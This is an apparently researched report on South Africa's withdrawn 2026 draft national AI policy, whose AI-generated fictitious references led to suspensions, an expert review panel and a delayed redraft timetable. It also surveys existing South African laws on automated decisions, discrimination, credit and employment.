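Anné Verhoef, who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that these tools are programmed always to give an answer, and that they predict which sources would make a text look credible. "Always" is too strong, since a chatbot can decline to answer. One connected to a search engine can also look up real articles. But an invented reference looks just like a real one, so the user still has to check that the sources exist.

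### Three steps to withdraw one draft

Before publishing, News24 asked DCDT whether it had used an AI tool for the text, the references or both. It also asked for evidence that the articles existed. The reply that News24 reported contained neither an answer nor evidence. DCDT said it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the draft's substance, integrity or policy direction.

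Malatsi soon contradicted his own department. In a statement on 26 April, which SAnews quoted, he said that internal questioning had confirmed that sources in the draft were fictitious. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

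*ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that in a television interview afterwards, he accepted responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight" and admitted that the draft had gone through several institutional processes without anyone noticing the problem.

Malatsi withdrew the draft, although publishing a corrected reference list and leaving the draft open for comment would have saved months. He did not yet know how the invented references had got in or how much of the text had come from the same tool, so it would have been hard to ask the public to spend another six weeks commenting on the document.

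Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) notes that he had made the announcement on X. This left in place Cabinet's decision to approve the draft for publication and the Government Gazette notice, which still invited comments until 10 June. The government did not explain why it took two further steps, but it probably did so because each decision had to be reversed through the same process that had produced it.

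On 5 June, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency who had announced the draft's approval in April, announced that Cabinet had approved its withdrawal. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said this would allow the government to rework the policy so that it achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. She did not give the invented references as a reason.

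The second step was a new notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which Malatsi signed on 4 June and the Gazette published on 12 June. It withdrew the draft "in its entirety", but only from the date of publication. Officially, the comment period had therefore run in full and closed two days before the withdrawal. Someone who followed only the Gazette could have spent the whole period writing a submission on a draft that the minister had abandoned in April.

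### What officials told MPs on 26 May

At the end of April, the ANC study group demanded that Malatsi explain himself to the portfolio committee. It also asked whether anyone would be disciplined, and called for people, rather than "AI-generated shortcuts", to produce the redraft. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, who had chaired the February briefing, signed the group's statement.

The committee then called DCDT to an online hearing on 26 May. Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced that MPs would ask about the implications of the withdrawal, the next steps and discipline. According to iAfrica, Malatsi told MPs that DCDT had realised, mainly after News24's exposé, that "up to a maximum of six references" came from an AI tool. News24 had reported at least six. In the published accounts, Malatsi did not explain how DCDT had ruled out more than six.

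His admission that DCDT learned of the problem from the press was embarrassing and may be incomplete. Article One had written to him the day before News24 published its story, and News24 had put its questions to the department before then. DCDT therefore had at least two warnings, but little time to act on them.

The fullest account of the hearing is Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, DCDT's director-general, told MPs that officials had translated a Chilean document from Spanish and used it as background material. She said the information behind the references came from that document. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, the committee's chair, asked whether the false references had really come from there. Jordan-Dyani did not confirm it and said the matter was still under investigation.

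Officials could plausibly have had such a document, since Chile was one of the five countries whose strategies DCDT had compared in 2024. But all five of News24's examples are about South Africa or Africa as a whole, and it is hard to see why a Chilean document would cite articles on those subjects. More likely, an AI tool produced the references while someone was translating the Chilean material or adapting it for South Africa. That would also fit Jordan-Dyani's other disclosure, that the two suspended officials had acknowledged the use of ChatGPT to edit the draft. DCDT has not confirmed this explanation either.

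Malatsi said that nobody had disclosed the use of AI or warned that some references were unverified. Subrathie asked whether there had been human oversight. Malatsi replied that there had been no "red flags" and that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. He accepted that DCDT had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". When MPs asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in a field that moves as fast as AI, he answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

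MPs complained that the presentation was too brief and dealt with the remedies rather than with what had happened. They also worried that DCDT might use the two suspended officials as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight.

The complaint about the presentation seems justified. The officials named a Chilean document and a chatbot, but the reports of the hearing do not cover when the references entered the draft, who added them or what the chatbot had been asked to do. An unfinished disciplinary process is a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker one to withhold a timeline, which DCDT could probably have drawn up by comparing saved versions of the draft.

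The worry about scapegoats also has some basis. Two officials may have failed to disclose their use of AI, but the minister's office, other departments and Cabinet all handled the draft afterwards. Jordan-Dyani denied that DCDT was looking for scapegoats and said the purpose was accountability.

### The investigation and the new rules

DCDT had confirmed the two precautionary suspensions on 30 April without releasing the officials' names. The Sunday newspaper Rapport named two men as the focus of the investigation, citing government sources, but MyBroadband could not confirm that they were the people suspended. A precautionary suspension keeps officials away from work during an investigation and is not a finding of guilt.

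At the hearing, Jordan-Dyani said the investigation was in its final stages. DCDT had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which she expected to begin within weeks. She promised to finish the process within 60 days and then update the committee. The 60 days, counted from the day she spoke, ended on 25 July.

ITWeb reported on 15 June that the investigation was still under way, which appears to be the last public report on its progress. DCDT does not seem to have published findings since, so it is unclear whether the two officials were disciplined or cleared, and whether DCDT still blames the Chilean document.

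DCDT has said more about its new internal rules on AI. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that staff may use AI tools but must disclose that use and check the results, and that someone must be accountable for any AI output in official work. She also wanted technical checks, so that DCDT would not have to rely on staff to admit using AI. The department was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other departments could use.

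The rules' progress is less clear. Moonstone reported in May that DCDT had begun developing them, while ITWeb reported in June that they had passed through the department's governance structures and that DCDT was enforcing them.

Disclosure would have helped in April, because a reviewer who knew that ChatGPT had edited the draft would have had a reason to check its sources. But people who break the rules are unlikely to disclose that they used AI. Detection software would not solve the problem either, since it can miss AI-written text or wrongly flag a person's own writing. The most reliable safeguard is for a second official to look up every reference before a document leaves the department, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

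Malatsi returned to the subject in September at a government technology conference. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his office had been "very, very robust in the feedback to the department from the very first draft". A few days later, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reported what he said his office had missed.

This fits what he had told MPs in May and adds that his office was closely involved in the draft from the beginning, which makes it harder to blame only two officials. It is also unclear what the feedback covered, because the published draft still had a circular definition of AI and a plan whose first year was already over.

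### Did the policy depend on the false references?

DCDT first said that the references did not affect the substance of the draft. Fourie told News24 that the credibility of the whole document would now be in doubt. The ANC's study group went further and called the references "foundational".

The footnotes are the best test of these claims because they link particular sources to particular passages. The first four chapters of the draft have 24 footnotes, and none cites any of News24's five examples. Most support basic explanations of AI, machine learning and deep learning. One supports the futures triangle and another a quotation from the OECD. The list of seven proposed bodies has no footnotes, and neither do the next four chapters, on policy options, emerging issues, governance and monitoring.

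The ANC's word "foundational" is therefore wrong for these parts of the draft, because no argument there would have lost its stated source if DCDT had deleted the five references. The case for an AI ombudsperson, for example, is unchanged.

But this is a weak defence, because DCDT gave no sources for those proposals. It cited no study showing that a fund like the Road Accident Fund would work for harm caused by AI. It also wrote that AI would add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030, without saying where the figure came from. Readers could not have checked the evidence for these claims even if the reference list had been accurate.

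To someone skimming the list, the false references also made it look as though DCDT had consulted more academic work on South African law and ethics than it had. All five are about AI in South Africa or Africa, the subject on which a South African policy most needs evidence. The list includes other local sources, such as the presidential commission's report and the submissions on the 2024 framework. But many of the scientific papers that DCDT cited in its footnotes are only loosely connected to the policy, including studies of heart scans, electricity use and share prices in Nepal.

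News24 checked the reference list at the end of the document, but the footnotes need checking too. DCDT's footnote on the futures triangle cites an article that Sohail Inayatullah supposedly published in 2008, while the reference list has a different article by him, published in another journal in 2023. The mismatch may just be careless editing, but the futures triangle shaped DCDT's whole analysis, so it matters whether the 2008 article exists.

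A bigger uncertainty is how much of the text ChatGPT wrote. Jordan-Dyani said officials had used it for editing, which could mean correcting the grammar or rewriting whole chapters. Some passages suggest that nobody read the final text closely. In the chapter on government services, DCDT planned to test AI policies "to create risks" before extending them. The list of measures that follows gives the correct aim, which is to *identify* risks. A careful reader would have caught the mistake, though a person could have made it as easily as a machine.

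The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research created by AI* reports that readers could not verify the research and that the public could no longer trust information from an official source. The loss of trust matters even if no proposal depended on the references, because DCDT was asking the public to trust it to oversee how everyone else used AI. McCrindle, in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, wrote for Article One that AI should serve the public rather than corporate interests. That may be right, but this case is weak evidence for it because officials failed by not checking their own work.

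Other commentators judged the policy separately from its references, and disagreed about its quality. Rachel Adams, in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, called much of the draft "very good". ITWeb contributor Phillip de Wet wrote that the false references were not among the draft's ten biggest problems. Cohen, in *SA's AI policy needs a reboot*, saw a chance to improve the draft but feared that the embarrassment would leave the country with no usable policy.

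They were right to treat the two questions separately. The false references are strong evidence that DCDT's checks did not work, but they have little bearing on whether South Africa should license high-risk AI or create an ombudsperson. Before 26 April, lawyers and investors had made serious criticisms of those proposals without mentioning the references.

### Other South African cases

A similar problem emerged at the Department of Home Affairs within days. News24 found more than 100 false references in the department's revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, MyBroadband reported, and the department suspended two officials. This brought suspensions across the two departments to four, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *South Africa Draft National AI Policy Reportedly Included Fictitious References*.

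Home Affairs said that the false references appeared only in a separate list and that the white paper itself still accurately reflected the government's position. DCDT had made much the same argument before Malatsi overruled it. The Home Affairs case was worse in one respect, because it involved a white paper, while DCDT's draft was only a proposal for comment. Two departments making the same mistake at about the same time suggests that the government as a whole lacked a routine check on references.

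South African courts had encountered the problem more than a year before DCDT published its draft. In January 2025, in *Mavundla*, the High Court in Pietermaritzburg could find only two of the nine judgments that a party's lawyers had relied on, and it referred the lawyers' conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates the profession. Ndlovu (2026) pointed out in *The AI policy that AI broke* that invented citations had also turned up in American courts and Australian government reports.

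Invented citations are more likely to be caught in court than in a policy, because the judge and the opposing lawyers have reasons to look up every case. Lawyers also have professional duties when they use AI, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *South Africa AI Justice Atlas* lists their code of conduct among the rules relevant to AI tools in court. No one at DCDT had the job of trying to prove the draft wrong before publication.

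## The redraft and its changing timetable

In May 2026, Malatsi appointed seven people from outside DCDT to look for weaknesses in the withdrawn draft, a group DCDT calls the National AI Expert Review Panel. One member works for the CSIR, the state's main research council, which dates the appointment to 1 May, five days after the withdrawal. Mzekandaba (2026) listed the panel's members in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*.

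| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand |
| Vukosi Marivate | Director of the University of Pretoria's African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence |
| Alison Gillwald | Professor at the University of Cape Town and member of the think tank Research ICT Africa |
| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans |
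| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission, which advises the government on long-term plans |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of the CSIR's centre for cyber and information security |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys |

Rosman told MyBroadband (*Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*) that Malatsi had picked the members himself and contacted them personally. At the hearing on 26 May, MPs questioned his selection criteria and asked why he had not held a colloquium with many more participants. According to ITWeb, Malatsi replied that he had wanted a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity in a "manageable team", and that DCDT would still consult other people.

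The individual choices are easy to defend. Gillwald's think tank had published the fullest criticism of the 2024 framework, so Malatsi did not choose only people likely to agree with his department. But DCDT listed no one from a trade union, a school or a hospital, although jobs, education and health were among the draft's main subjects.

Some members also work for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The April 2026 draft would have given the CSIR a seat on the proposed regulators' forum, and any large law firm may have clients who would need a licence for high-risk AI. Almost anyone who knows the field has such ties. DCDT required the members to declare conflicts of interest, according to Moonstone, and those declarations would be most useful if the public could read them.

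The seven members work without pay, and DCDT covers only costs such as travel and venues. This protects them from the suspicion that the department bought their approval, but they have to fit the review around their jobs.

### What the panel can and cannot do

Jeanette Morwane, an acting deputy director-general at DCDT, told MPs that the panel would advise the minister but not write the policy. DCDT gives the panel a framing document, which sets out the government's priorities and the direction it wants the policy to take. The panel assesses the withdrawn draft against that document, the available evidence and practice in other countries. It then identifies the sections DCDT should revise, expand or remove, and explains why. It also answers written questions from the minister.

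Malatsi considers the recommendations, and a team inside DCDT rewrites the text. The panel then gives a final opinion on whether the new version reflects its advice and whether any serious concerns remain.

If the panel found no evidence that the proposed AI Insurance Superfund would work and recommended dropping it, Malatsi could still keep it. The panel could record its disagreement in the final opinion but could not stop the draft from going to Cabinet. If DCDT kept that opinion private, people commenting on the redraft would not know that the government's own experts had objected.

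This division of work follows the Presidency's guide. Malatsi, who had conceded that the government lacked the capability to lead policy in this field, also hoped that officials would learn by working with the panel. If the panel had written the whole policy, officials would have learned less and might not have been able to defend it or carry it out.

DCDT asked the panel to recommend real, published sources "to replace fictitious citations", which is less sensible than the panel's other tasks. When a cited source turns out not to exist, the writer should check whether the claim is true before looking for better evidence. Finding new sources to fit the existing claims would produce a cleaner reference list without making the policy any better founded. The panel can avoid this because its mandate also allows it to recommend removing a position.

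Press accounts of the hearing differ on who else would shape the text. Mzekandaba quoted Malatsi as saying that the *department* should keep a prominent role in finalising the policy, and MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced* (2026) has nearly the same wording. The Citizen gave that role to *Parliament*. The first version is almost certainly right, since Malatsi was explaining why DCDT would have an internal drafting team. Readers of The Citizen would have expected MPs to have far more influence than they got.

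### How much of the policy will change?

In May, Malatsi told MPs that much of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested" before the invented references came to light. MyBroadband reported that the withdrawn text would serve as the basis for the new one.

The lack of opposition is weak evidence that the draft's substance was sound. The draft had been open for only sixteen days of a comment period of about sixty, and organisations often comment near the deadline. By then, Werksmans had already warned of disputes over authority between the proposed bodies, and Stafford Masie had called for one office instead of seven.

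By late July the plan had apparently become more ambitious. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would provide guidelines and leave sectors to write their own AI strategies.

"Radical" may overstate the change, because Mashologu had already told MPs in February that each sector would write its own strategy. The April 2026 draft also scheduled both national guidelines and sector strategies for 2026/27. The rethink would be radical if guidelines and strategies replaced the central parts of the draft, such as the AI Regulatory Authority, the Ombudsperson and the possible licence for high-risk systems. DCDT has not published a text that shows whether they will.

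A policy built mainly on sector strategies would suit some uses of AI better than others. The health department and medical regulators could reasonably write the rules for software that detects tumours, but recruitment software is used in many sectors. If a bank, a hospital and a supermarket all used the same program to reject job applicants, the applicants could have different rights in each sector, or none if no sector's strategy covered hiring. The national guidelines would therefore need to set minimum protections that apply in every sector.

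When Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the draft policy in June, it wanted the rework to establish "national standards on the ethical use of AI", SAnews reported. National standards and sector strategies are compatible only if the standards come first and the sectors cannot weaken them.

The portfolio committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, has given the clearest public account of what MPs want. In a speech on 29 July, which Mzekandaba reported, she said the committee considered the existing institutions "sufficient" and thought they only needed better coordination. Adopting that view would remove most of the seven new bodies. She put her hopes in a forum that brings together ICASA, the Film and Publication Board, the Information Regulator and the authority that manages .za internet addresses.

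She named ICASA, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission as the three powerful regulators that already have to deal with AI products, but of the three, she included only ICASA in her list of members for her proposed forum. A forum without the other two could do little to coordinate them.

She also described a "reasoning governance gap". In her view, current laws deal with what goes into an AI system, such as personal data, and what comes out, such as labels on AI-generated content, but hardly with how the system gets from one to the other. The April 2026 draft had tried to address this by requiring "sufficient explainability". The redraft will have to make that requirement more precise if it is to close the gap she described.

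### The same date for a less advanced policy

DCDT presented a timetable at the May hearing. The panel would start with an orientation in June, review the draft in July and combine its recommendations in August. Officials would write until September, and the panel would give its final opinion in October. The redraft would go to Cabinet in November, and the public would see it in January 2027. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported the last two dates.

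MyBroadband called the version due in January the "next and final draft" and wrote that Cabinet would give it final approval beforehand. That was a mistake, because in November Cabinet would only have decided whether to release the redraft for comment.

The plan gave the ministers' clusters and Cabinet about two months, November and December. The Presidency's standard allows three months, and the earlier draft had waited almost six months for ministers in 2025 and 2026. The January date was therefore optimistic from the start.

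By September the timetable had changed. Schutters reported on 21 September that Malatsi was committed to submitting the redraft to Cabinet by the end of the financial year, and four days later Whitehead described it as slipping to March 2027. On 29 October van Rooyen confirmed that Cabinet would receive it by March, months later than promised, and that public comment would follow only then.

Every version of the plan has included the date 31 March 2027, which makes the delay easy to miss. In February, officials planned to finish the policy by that date. In May, Malatsi still spoke of a "policy outcome" by the end of the financial year. Since September, the plan has been for Cabinet to first receive the redraft by 31 March, with the comment period, the revision and the second Cabinet decision to follow.

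The reasons for the delay are less clear than the dates. The May plan gave DCDT about two months to rewrite an 86-page policy, and its unpaid advisers had other jobs. If the July rethink was as large as van Rooyen's headline suggests, officials also had to write new proposals instead of correcting old ones, as they had expected to do. Either could explain several months of delay, but DCDT is not known to have given either as a reason.

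### Could the policy still be finished in 2026/27?

It almost certainly could not. DCDT originally gave the public about 60 days to comment on the April 2026 draft. A period of that length would have to begin by 30 January 2027 to end on 31 March, which would leave DCDT no time to read the comments.

The May plan did not realistically allow enough time to keep the promise either. If DCDT had published the redraft on 1 January, the earliest day in its target month, comments would have closed on 2 March. Officials would have had 29 days to study them, revise the policy, complete a final SEIAS and take the result through the clusters and Cabinet. Malatsi nevertheless told MPs at the same hearing that he aimed to finish within the financial year.

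The last row of the table assumes that Cabinet approves the redraft on 31 March and that the later steps take as long as they did in 2026. That year, the earlier draft was published nine days after Cabinet's combined meeting ended, and comments were due 61 days after publication.

| Case | Comments open | Comments close | Position on 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case under the May plan | 1 January 2027 | 2 March 2027 | 29 days left for all remaining steps |
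| Latest start for a 60-day period within 2026/27 | 30 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 | No time left |
| Cabinet approval on 31 March, at the pace of 2026 | 9 April 2027 | 9 June 2027 | Comments not yet open |

Shortening the comment period from sixty days to thirty would not be enough to keep the original promise. Comments on a draft published on 9 April would still close in May, after the financial year had ended.

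The finishing date depends on how quickly DCDT handles the comments. The Presidency's standard allows one to two months for designing a policy. If DCDT revises the text in that time, and the clusters and Cabinet take three months, Cabinet could adopt the policy in October or November 2027. If DCDT repeated its earlier pace, with ten months of work inside government and almost six more waiting for ministers, Cabinet would adopt it in about October 2028. That estimate is pessimistic because those ten months included writing the first draft.

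In February, officials scheduled the sector strategies, regulations and guidelines for 2027/28. Even the quicker outcome, adoption of the policy in November 2027, would leave less than five months of that year for them. If DCDT still issues the rules after the policy, as it described, most of them would probably arrive in 2028/29.

### The 30 November deadline

Van Rooyen's report of 29 October said the policy team was racing to meet a 30 November deadline. The deadline cannot have been for submission to Cabinet or for publication, because both came later in the same timetable.

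The 30 November date most likely refers to a finished draft, ready for the rest of the government to consider. The SEIAS unit can take up to 30 days over a complex proposal, and the Presidency's standard allows three months for the clusters and Cabinet. Together, these periods almost exactly fill the four months between 30 November and the end of March. Under the May plan, officials were to finish drafting in September, so if this reading is right, the work was about two months behind.

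If that is right, the schedule leaves almost no room for delay. The December holidays fall near its start, and a SEIAS form for the clusters expires after two months. A form issued in mid-December would lapse in mid-February, possibly before some of the ministers' meetings.

It is unclear whether the team met the deadline. Whitehead reported in October that DCDT intends to keep the redraft private until Cabinet approves it for comment, so the public would not know even if it were months late. MPs could ask about its progress, but they learned little when they did so in November.

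### "No mandate" to brief Parliament

On 24 November, six days before the deadline, TechCentral reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told the portfolio committee they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was also weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, treated the episode as a failure by the officials.

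The officials may have had good reasons for caution. Cabinet had not seen the redraft, and an official who describes a proposal that ministers later reject can embarrass the government. DCDT had also suspended two of their colleagues over the policy's previous version, which would make most people reluctant to speak without clear permission.

But the need to keep the text private does not explain the refusal. In February 2026, officials told the committee about the April draft's purpose, the planned oversight and the remaining steps, although Cabinet had not seen that draft either. They could have done the same in November without sharing the redraft. At the least, they could have explained what was due on 30 November, why the January date had slipped and whether the panel had finished its review.

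Responsibility probably lies with Malatsi rather than the officials who attended, since he is the minister who answers for the policy and the missing mandate was presumably his to give. The refusal also fitted badly with the committee's request in May, when Parliament announced that MPs wanted to hear about a "credible and consultative" way forward.

Section 56 of the Constitution allows the committee, like any committee of the National Assembly, to summon any person to give evidence and to require any institution to report to it. It is unclear whether MPs responded by calling Malatsi himself or by setting a date for a full briefing. Either would be more useful than questioning the same officials again before they are authorised to answer.

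### Speed, care and early publication

Malatsi said in May that the department had to move quickly to avoid a long "policy vacuum". Sangoni-Diko agreed in July that waiting for perfect rules "is a luxury that we do not have". She argued that AI changes continuously and that South African officials had often finished regulating one technology just as another replaced it. Her example was the long dispute over set-top boxes, the devices that let older televisions receive digital broadcasts.

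While the policy is delayed, departments waiting for it may put off their own strategies, and companies cannot plan for duties that nobody has described. But finishing the policy a few months sooner would not by itself give new rights to a person refused a loan, because those rights depend on the later regulations. A hurried policy that did not settle which regulator does what would only move the delay to the next stage.

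After what happened in April, a second draft with invented sources or indefensible proposals would probably do more damage than a late one. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) saw the withdrawal as a chance to improve AI governance through scientific rigour, expert oversight and greater transparency. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the redraft must win back public trust. On 1 December, Whitehead (2026) likewise described the reset in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* as an opportunity to build rules in from the start rather than add them afterwards.

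The redraft can be careful without being secret, though. Outside readers found the false references within about two weeks of publication, after every official check had missed them. Keeping the redraft private until March or later delays this scrutiny until ministers have committed themselves to the text, when mistakes are more embarrassing to correct.

In July, Sangoni-Diko said policymakers could no longer "retreat behind closed doors" and expect their rules to last for decades. Four months later, her own committee was excluded from the discussions.

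A reasonable argument for keeping drafts private is that ministers need room to disagree before they settle on a common position, especially in a coalition. If DCDT published every version, lobbyists could pick out the clauses they disliked and press individual ministers to block them. Panel members might also give more guarded advice if they expected newspapers to report it.

That argument applies to contested proposals, such as whether to license high-risk AI, but not to the reference list. DCDT could publish the list now, and anyone could check it without learning what ministers had decided. Publishing the panel's terms of reference and a current timetable would be just as harmless. The panel's final opinion could appear with the redraft when the comment period opens, so that the public can compare the two.

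DCDT may also have a suitable document for earlier consultation. The panel's mandate includes reviewing a "draft discussion document" as well as the draft policy. There is a precedent, since DCDT published a discussion document in April 2024, nearly two years before Cabinet approved a full draft. DCDT could publish a paper setting out the main choices, such as whether to have one regulator or several, and collect comments while the redraft moved through the clusters. The formal comment period would still have to follow, but officials would enter it knowing the main objections, and MPs could question them about the paper in the meantime.

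## The rules that apply to AI without the policy

Lenders, employers and government agencies that use AI must obey laws that Parliament passed long before DCDT began the policy, and those laws generally apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Michalsons lists six, covering data protection, access to information, electronic transactions, consumer protection, employment equity and cybercrime. *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*, an iAfrica report on the February briefing, says the country has "relied on self-regulation" for AI since 2020. That is true of duties written specially for AI, such as testing a model before its release, but misleading about most everyday uses.

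### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Section 71 of POPIA comes closest to a rule about AI. It prohibits a decision about someone when all of these are true:

- Automated processing was the sole basis for the decision.
- The processing was meant to build a profile of the person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability, health, location or performance at work.
- The decision has legal consequences for the person or affects them substantially.

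There are two exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision connected with making or carrying out a contract if the person got what they asked for or the organisation took "appropriate measures" to protect their interests. It may also automate a decision governed by a law or an approved code of conduct that specifies such measures.

The contract exception covers many of the decisions people worry about, because loans, jobs, insurance and leases all involve contracts. For those decisions, section 71 works more as a right to be heard than as a ban. The organisation must let the person make representations, and must give them "sufficient information about the underlying logic" to do so.

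POPIA's standard is better than the April 2026 draft's "sufficient explainability" because it specifies what the information must be sufficient for. A bank that tells an applicant only that her score was too low has not given her enough information to contest the decision.

The main weakness of section 71 is the word "solely". If an official merely clicks to approve the software's refusals, the organisation can argue that a person made the decisions, so the section does not apply. European data protection authorities do not accept such a token check as human involvement, but POPIA leaves the question open. In April, Werksmans urged its readers to ask for stronger rights over automated decisions, and a definition of human involvement would be a good first request.

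### When the state decides

Section 33 of the Constitution gives everyone a right to administrative action that is lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and to written reasons if the action harms their rights. The mother whose child's grant an AI system wrongly refused could use this right today. Under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000, she has 90 days to ask for reasons, and the agency can take up to 90 days to give them. A court can set the refusal aside if the agency ignored relevant facts. These laws give her more than the April 2026 draft could have.

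Section 9 of the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination by the state and by private persons. Parliament gave effect to this in an equality statute passed in 2000, which covers indirect discrimination. A lender's system that never uses race but marks people down for living in a former township could therefore be unlawful. Once the complainant has made a basic case, the lender must prove that it did not discriminate or that its treatment was fair.

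### Credit, contracts, copyright and crime

Borrowers have stronger rights than most people affected by automated decisions. Under the National Credit Act of 2005, a lender must give the main reason for a refusal in writing if the applicant asks. The Act also prohibits scoring models that sort people on any ground listed in the Constitution's ban on unfair discrimination. These duties apply even if a person took part in the decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding a token human check.

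The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 treats software as goods and makes the producer, importer, distributor and retailer liable for injury or property damage that defective goods cause, even without negligence. When several of them are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. If a diagnostic tool missed a patient's tumour because of a defect, she could probably claim from the hospital or the supplier without first establishing which was at fault. DCDT wanted its AI Insurance Superfund to solve a similar problem, but did not explain what the fund would add to this law. The fund could, for example, pay people whose supplier is bankrupt or abroad. The Act also does little for someone whose only loss is a refused loan.

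Contracts made by software are generally binding. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in South Africa* points to the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, under which a company that sells through an "electronic agent" is presumed to have agreed to the terms even if no employee reviewed them. The rule matters more now that AI agents can negotiate and buy things on their own.

Copyright law is harder to apply. The Copyright Act of 1978 allows copying for purposes such as private study, criticism and news reporting, but has no specific exception for training AI. A developer who copied South African novels in Johannesburg to train a model would be taking a legal risk. But developers train most large models abroad, where the Act does not apply. The Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work as its author. Patent law is less settled. In 2021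 the patent office registered an invention with an AI system named as the inventor, but the office checks only the form of an application, not its substance, so the registration is weak evidence of what a court would decide.

The Cybercrimes Act of 2020 makes it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including a "simulated" image, so it covers sexual deepfakes. Cloning a manager's voice to trick a company out of money is fraud, as it would be with a forged letter. But a fake video of a politician conceding an election would be a crime only in some circumstances, for example if it incited violence.

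These laws punish or compensate for particular harms and do not ban any type of AI. The Institute for Security Studies' *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa*, written before the EU's first bans took effect in February 2025, noted that South Africa had taken no steps to prohibit AI technologies it considered unsafe. The EU's bans cover some systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime.

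### What a rejected job applicant can demand

Suppose a woman in Durban applies for a job at a supermarket chain. Software scores her CV, marking her down for a two-year gap in her work history when she was caring for her children, and sends a rejection four minutes later.

| What she can demand | Law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The personal information the company holds about her, and corrections to it | POPIA | She has to know what to ask for |
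| Enough about the system's logic to argue her case, and a chance to do so | POPIA, section 71 | It applies only if software alone made the decision |
| A ruling on whether the company discriminated against her | Employment Equity Act of 1998 | She needs evidence about other applicants |
| Compensation | POPIA and the Employment Equity Act | She has to show that the company broke the law |

Discrimination is her most promising claim. The Employment Equity Act protects applicants as well as employees, and it lists sex and family responsibility among the prohibited grounds. Women are more likely than men to have such a gap. She has six months to refer the dispute to the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration, a free public service, and can then go to the Labour Court. If she relies on a listed ground, the company must prove that it did not discriminate or that its practice was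 justified.

A stricter rule might apply if the company had used a game or a recorded interview to assess her personality. Employers may use psychological tests and similar assessments only if they have been scientifically shown to be valid and reliable, and are fair to all groups. Software that only sorts CVs is probably not such a test, even though it can exclude many more people.

The law lacks several of the protections she would need most. POPIA requires the company to tell her why it is collecting her information, but does not expressly require it to disclose that it will use software to assess her. She might guess this from being rejected in four minutes, but a company could delay its rejections by a day. She can make representations, but POPIA does not guarantee that a person will read them. A private employer has no general duty to explain why it rejected someone. No law requires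 the company to test its software for bias before using it, or to publish how many men and women it rejects.

A cashier whom the same chain replaced with AI would have more rights. The Labour Relations Act of 1995 requires employers to consult workers before dismissing them for technological reasons, including about ways to avoid the dismissals. DLA Piper expects this pro-employee approach to influence how and where companies use AI.

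Employers can fill some of the gaps with their own policies. Fasken's *AI regulation progress in South Africa* (2026) predicted that workplace AI policies may become a standard part of employment law, as data protection policies did after POPIA. An employer could promise in its policy that a person will review every rejection, but an outside applicant would find that promise hard to enforce.

### What the regulators have done

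The Information Regulator could make section 71 much clearer without waiting for the redraft. POPIA allows it to approve or issue codes of conduct for particular sectors, and requires those codes to cover automated decisions. A code for recruiters could define what counts as human involvement and require them to tell applicants about scoring software.

The Information Regulator does not appear to have issued such a code, or guidance on section 71, in 2025 or 2026. The Democratic Alliance's *Regulating and Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Under a DA Government* (2026) says the regulator had started internal discussions about ChatGPT and similar tools, but seemed more concerned with direct marketing and surveillance than with AI itself.

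The financial regulators have been more active. In November 2025 the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, published a joint report on AI in their sector. About half of the banks and payment companies in their survey were using AI, compared with fewer than a tenth of insurers and lenders. The report described benefits and risks but set no rules. However, the two authorities already have binding standards on technology risk and, since June 2025, on cybersecurity. These apply to a bank's AI systems as well as its other software.

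Protection is therefore uneven. A bank has a supervisor that knows roughly how widely the sector uses AI and can inspect the bank's systems, while a recruitment agency may be using equally consequential software without any regulator having asked about it.

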